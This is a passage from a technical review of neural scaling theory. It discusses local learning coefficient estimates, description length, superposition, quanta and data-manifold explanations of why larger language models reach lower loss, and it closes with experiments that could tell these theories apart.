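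A model can have a free direction even when neither parameter can be removed. If the correct product w₁w₂ is 1, setting either parameter to zero makes the output 0. If the output were w₁ + w₂ instead, λ would still be 1/2, but either parameter could be set to zero if the other were adjusted to compensate. A low LLC therefore shows that the parameters can vary with little effect on the loss, but not whether any part of the model can be removed.

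### Description length and compression

The LLC also has a meaning in bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who transmits a dataset by first describing a model and then encoding the data with its predictions. The sender only has to specify a region of settings that work almost equally well, and a larger region takes fewer bits to specify. With n data points, a tolerance of about 1/n is precise enough, and the cost of describing the model grows as

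description length ≈ λ log₂ n

For a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. A two-parameter model with both parameters determined by the data would need about 20 bits, and the product model about 10, ignoring terms that grow more slowly. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can match the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

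By the same reasoning, a model with a higher LLC should need more precise weights. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each of several training checkpoints, they found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, the precision needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 for the checkpoints included in the fit.

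This correlation is weaker support than it appears, because both quantities generally rise during training and would also correlate with anything else that rose steadily over the same period. When the researchers removed random attention heads, the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC. The link they found is therefore between the LLC and tolerance of rounding, and they have not established one with removable heads.

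### Estimates that hardly depend on size

If the LLC were known at every size, it could show whether larger models have a growing share of free directions. Nobody can yet measure it well enough. Researchers estimate it by starting from the trained weights and taking many small steps that combine random noise, a pull towards lower loss and a pull back to the start:

estimate = nβ × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss of the trained model)

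Here nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Lau and colleagues found the method accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no nonlinear steps, so the correct value can be derived from theory. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that even for these networks, the exact value at a typical setting becomes infeasible to compute as the networks grow.

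Urdshals and colleagues estimated local learning coefficients (LLCs) in the hundreds for Pythia models of every size. The 6.9B model would have an LLC of 3.45 billion if all its parameters were fully determined. An LLC of 500 would mean that the leading term in the model's description length was only about 19,000 bits, roughly a page of text. Urdshals and colleagues describe their estimates as unrealistic.

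The settings nearly guarantee such values. The researchers set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 300 means the sampled models' loss is 10 higher than the trained model's. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8, so an estimate in the millions would require sampled models far worse than guessing. The similar values for small and large models therefore aren't evidence that the two have similar complexity.

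The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that, for a single trained model, the estimate varied steadily with how strongly the sampler was pulled back to its starting point. Urdshals and colleagues used steps more than 300 times as large for the smallest Pythia model as for the 6.9B one. For these reasons, they compare checkpoints of one model rather than models of different sizes.

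### No sharp line between pinned and free

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual sampler moves each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size. This changes the model's predictions, so the sampler explores settings far outside the region the LLC is supposed to describe. They kept their own samples within a region where predictions stay almost the same, and varied one attention head or MLP at a time on a bracket-matching task.

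Inside that region, the estimate is close to half the number of directions in which the loss curves more steeply than some threshold. But the curvature ranges continuously from steep to almost flat, with no gap separating pinned directions from free ones. When Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold a hundredfold, the count rose about sixteenfold. The number of parameters in use for this model therefore depends on the threshold. Comparing models of different sizes would require the same threshold for each, and Ji and colleagues studied only one size.

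Removing heads and MLPs with higher geometric estimates tended to do more damage. The rank correlation between estimate and damage was 0.64 in the finished model, but it fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets.

The eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another on this task, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Over training, changes in the heads' total curvature correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Adding up curvature head by head therefore misses the same redundancy that ablating one head at a time misses.

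An LLC estimate for the whole group should do better, because it counts shared directions only once. If the eight heads were exact copies whose outputs added up, the group's value would be an eighth of the sum of the separate values. Ji and colleagues found that it was only 5.8 per cent lower than the sum. This may mean that the heads compensate for one another while computing different things. But when the sampler stays very close to the trained weights, the separate values add up to almost exactly the group's value whether or not the heads overlap, so a small gap is weak evidence against duplication.

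## Theories of what added parameters do

Three kinds of theory try to explain why adding parameters lowers the loss, which measurements of stored bits or curvature leave unexplained. They disagree about what the parameters add. In superposition theory, a wider model mostly separates features that a narrower one already had. In quanta theory, a larger model learns more skills. In data-manifold theories, a larger model fits the same function more closely. Researchers worked out all three on systems much simpler than a transformer, so applying them to a transformer's heads and neurons takes extra assumptions.

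### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. The input x has n numbers, one per feature, and the network has to pass them through only m numbers:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to important features.

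If most features are active most of the time, a network with m dimensions stores the m most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is rarely active, the network stores more than m features by letting their directions overlap.

The simplest case is two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. The ReLU is essential, because without it the second output would be −0.6. If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, and both are wrong. But if each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000.

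Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, widening a model could reduce the noise without adding any features.

### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy model to study how the loss falls with width. They gave the features different frequencies and controlled how many the network represented. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero, while a term that pushes every vector towards length 1 keeps them all.

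In the weak regime, a network of width m represents roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. The loss follows a power law in width only if the feature frequencies follow a power law in rank. If the feature at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)).

In the strong regime, the network represents all the features at every width, and the loss comes from interference. When one feature is active, reading another picks up the overlap between their directions, and the error is the square of that overlap. For random unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m, because the overlap is one vector's coordinate along the other, and the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1.

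| | Width 1,000 | Width 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Typical overlap | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Relative loss, strong regime | 1 | 0.25 |
| Relative loss, weak regime with α = 1.2 | 1 | 0.76 |

At the same depth, the wider model has about 16 times as many parameters. In the strong regime, the extra parameters reduce interference fourfold but add no features. A better arrangement of the vectors can't lower their average squared overlap much further. For 50,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, that average is at least 0.00098 in any arrangement.

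The 1/m rule held in the toy model for several very different patterns of frequency. When frequencies fell steeply, with α above about 1.5, the loss instead fell faster, roughly as m^(−2(α−1)). Liu, Liu and Gore observed the switch between the two rules but could not derive it.

### From the toy model to language models

To compare the theory with real models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token as a feature and the matching row of the output matrix as that feature's direction. They tested OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, in the range where the toy model gives a loss of 1/m. They then fitted the losses with a term for width and a constant for everything else, and got a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models they inferred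 0.88 ± 0.06.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, objects that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole. The overlap result is weak evidence even for the output layer, since random rows would also give 1/m. The fitted exponent can't be attributed to width alone, because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu, Liu and Gore accept this, and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates because developers keep width and depth roughly in balance.

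In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 152 combinations of depth and width, at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46, so with ten times the parameters, the best model would be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide. If interference between features were the only source of loss, the best model for a fixed number of parameters would be very wide and shallow. The layers must therefore contribute something that the toy model leaves out, at least in models this small.

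The toy model leaves out computation. It only has to preserve the features it receives, whereas a transformer's layers compute new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that computing features needs far more width than storing them. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store a number of yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with its width, m. But if a network must be able to compute any chosen list of features of the form "A and B", depending on its weights, the length of that list can grow no faster than about m²/log m at fixed depth and precision. The limit applies to the whole family of tasks, and a particular list may be much easier. Still, a model could have room to represent every token but lack the parameters to compute every useful combination. Added parameters could then raise structural complexity even if strong superposition describes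 the output layer correctly.

### Quanta theory

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that prediction depends on a large set of discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this theory, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used ones first. "Quantization" here is unrelated to storing weights at lower precision.

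Suppose that quantum k matters for a share p of tokens that is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has

loss = a + (b − a) × (total share of tokens that need an unlearned quantum)

The total share is, up to a constant factor, the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters can learn N/C quanta, so the amount by which the loss exceeds a falls as N^(−α).

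In this theory, a model's structural complexity grows in proportion to its size, though its loss falls slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on the six smallest of the seven Pythia models they plotted. With that exponent, a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its loss above *a*.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 small tasks of very different frequencies. Networks learned each task abruptly once they were large enough, and rarer tasks generally required larger networks. The average loss still fell smoothly as networks grew. In the Pythia language models, the loss on a few tokens drops sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improves at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. This concession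 is important because a theory that allows any number of quanta per token can fit almost any curve.

They also tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. They grouped tokens whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same parts to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The slope of group size against rank was −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.083, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta found this way often match no interpretable skill, and that the theory treats skills as independent when some build on others.

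### Later tests of quanta theory

In the most direct test so far, *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on text that included examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per training batch to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks well when examples were rarer, and they also did better on unseen examples, so they had not just memorised the answers.

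This supports the claim that larger models learn rarer skills, but not the claim that each skill is all or nothing. In a simpler model that Huang and colleagues could solve exactly, each task has many features, and a network of width N keeps the N features with the greatest utility, meaning the task's frequency times the feature's strength. Take a common task that makes up 92 per cent of the data and a rare one that makes up 8 per cent, each with features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on:

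| Width | Feature added | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.92 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.23 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.10 |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.08 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.06 |

The network begins to learn the rare task only at width 4, and further increases in width then improve the common one again. Extra width therefore adds new skills and improves old ones.

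Quanta theory attributes a small model's failures to lack of room, but Huang and colleagues found a further cause in training. In a small model, updates from ordinary text tend to undo what it learned from a rare example before the next such example arrives, so it can fail to learn a skill that it could have represented. Models learned the task less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced bursts. In the 20M model, the updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the task, while in the 1B model they were almost perpendicular to it. This interference is between training updates, unlike the interference between active features in the toy model of superposition.

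Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the assumption that skills are independent. In their version, a network learns a skill sooner if more examples need it and if the skills already learned make it easier. They tested this on logic tasks, some of which could build on the answers to others. When the composite tasks were only 1.1 times as common as the simpler tasks they could build on, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks directly. The same behaviour can therefore have a different internal structure depending on the training data, so model size alone is not enough to predict how many components produce it. These experiments followed networks through training and did not compare networks of different sizes.

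*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that quanta theory predicts the scaling exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

Limited data could explain why some large models have spare weights. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, or quantum, a fixed amount of text limits how many skills a model of any size can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula in which parameters and unique text jointly limit that number. A model with more parameters than it needs for the skills it can learn from its text would have spare capacity. That would fit OPT-66B, whose loss did not rise when half of its weights were removed, though nobody has shown that lack of data was the reason.

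### Data-manifold theories

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat prediction as fitting a smooth function on a surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. A network with N parameters in effect cuts the surface into about N patches and fits a flat piece to each. If each patch has sides of length s, it takes about s^(−d) patches to cover the surface, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of that error, so

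loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Doubling the parameters halves the avoidable part of the loss on a surface with 4 dimensions, but cuts it by only about 5 per cent on one with 50.

The formula worked well when small networks learned to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, but less well for language. The exponent for GPT-style models was about 0.076, which would imply 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They had expected 4/d to be only a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure is easier to fit. For example, a network can learn the sum of two unrelated functions by fitting each one separately. In their tests of this case, the exponent depended only on the harder function, while the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two functions' dimensions. The language result is consistent with that lower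 limit, which is a much weaker prediction than a specific value.

The theory also implies that models of all sizes map the data to a surface of the same dimension. In the imitation experiments and an image task, the measured dimension rose by only about 10 per cent across network sizes. The flat nearest-neighbour estimates in Pythia are also consistent with this. But strong superposition would also leave the dimension unchanged, and it is doubtful that the Pythia estimates measure a true dimension.

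*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) calls this the resolution-limited regime and describes a second, variance-limited regime. In the second regime, the amount of data is fixed and the network is already very wide, and its predictions fluctuate around those of an infinitely wide network. The variance of these fluctuations and the remaining excess loss are both proportional to 1/width, so extra width lowers the loss by averaging out noise.

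### What each theory predicts

The table shows what should happen as models grow. The entries for ablation concern the removal of one dimension or component at a time.

| Theory | Number of features | Components per behaviour | Tolerance of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong superposition | Stays the same | No prediction | Rises |
| Weak superposition | Rises | No prediction | Rises on average, stays the same for a given feature |
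| Quanta | Rises | Stays the same for a single skill, rises if a behaviour uses many | Rises on average, stays the same for a given skill |
| Data manifold | Stays the same | Rises, if patches correspond to components | No prediction |

Under strong superposition, removing one dimension from a model of width m and rescaling the rest raises the average squared overlap from 1/m to 1/(m − 1). The increase is 0.1 per cent at a width of 1,000 and 0.025 per cent at 4,000, so removing a single dimension does less harm in a wider model. But removing half of the dimensions doubles the overlap at any width, which leaves the model no better than one built at half the width. As with layers that average out one another's errors, removing dimensions one at a time would make the wider model look redundant even though all of its width contributes to performance.

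According to quanta theory, the average component matters less in a larger model because the added components serve rare skills. Components for a common skill should matter as much as they do in a smaller model. A result from Gurnee and colleagues seems to contradict this: zeroing a French neuron did far less harm in the larger model. Quanta theory could explain the result if the larger model had divided French into many narrower skills, or if other parts of the model compensated for the zeroed neuron.

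Under this theory, removing the least used half of the quanta should leave a model about as good as one half its size. Removing a random half should badly damage a model of any size, because it would lose many common skills. Under strong superposition, it should not matter which half of the dimensions is removed, since every feature is spread over all of them.

The entries for data-manifold theories are the least certain. These theories describe the function that a network fits, so their "features" can only mean the independent directions in which the data vary. They don't specify which heads or neurons fit which patch of the manifold, or whether others could replace them.

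### Why a matching exponent isn't enough

Different mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Quanta theory and weak superposition both add up the frequencies of whatever the model has not learned, so they share a formula. Bahri and colleagues derive the same formula for linear models from how quickly the data's variance falls from one direction to the next. A loss proportional to 1/width can come from overlapping features or from random fluctuations in a network with no superposition. The second explanation strictly applies only when data are scarce relative to the network's size, which is not how developers usually train language models.

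The exponent also depends on how researchers fit it. The Pythia value of 0.083 describes the whole loss, while the Chinchilla formula first subtracts the loss that no model can avoid and gives 0.34. The next table shows what each value would mean for the three theories. Its first row uses Liu, Liu and Gore's estimate that parameter count in the Chinchilla models grew as width to the power 2.52.

| Quantity | With exponent 0.083 | With exponent 0.34 | Value for comparison |
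|---|---|---|---|
| Width exponent (superposition) | 0.21 | 0.86 | 1, predicted |
| Slope of skill frequencies (quanta) | −1.08 | −1.34 | −1.24 ± 0.2, measured |
| Lowest dimension allowed (data manifold) | 48 | 12 | Above 90, measured |

The quanta measurement agrees with both exponents, although one is four times the other. The data-manifold measurement is above the limit in both cases. The result is close to superposition theory's prediction only with the second exponent. Subtracting the unavoidable loss is reasonable, because even a perfect model could not predict every word, but the match then depends on estimating that loss correctly.

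### Measurements that could separate the theories

Changing the training data is more informative than fitting another curve. An experimenter could train models of several widths on artificial text while controlling how quickly the frequency of its features falls with rank. If α rose from 1.2 to 1.4, the scaling exponent should double from 0.2 to 0.4 under weak superposition or quanta theory. It should stay near 1 under strong superposition, and under a data-manifold theory it should change only if the dimension of the data changed. Bahri and colleagues did a similar experiment with image classifiers. Merging the classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while changing the images affected it strongly. This is consistent with the idea that the inputs set the exponent, but the experiment did not vary feature frequency separately.

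Researchers could use planted skills to test quanta theory against strong superposition, by checking whether a small model lacks the feature for each skill or has it with more interference. The invented tasks in OLMo point towards missing or incomplete features, but they cover only two skills. The answer may also be different for tokens than for rare abilities, because a model has to represent a token to output it but can do without a rare ability. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size to check whether skills arrive all at once, since a sudden drop in the loss on one token could be an accident of a single run.

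Shi and colleagues propose testing the superposition account by checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. A stricter test would keep the width fixed and change only the overlaps. Changing the weight decay does this in the toy model, where models with stronger superposition have a lower loss at the same width. In a language model, changing the weight decay would also affect the attention heads and MLPs, so the experimenter would have to change it only for the output matrix and keep the rest of training the same.
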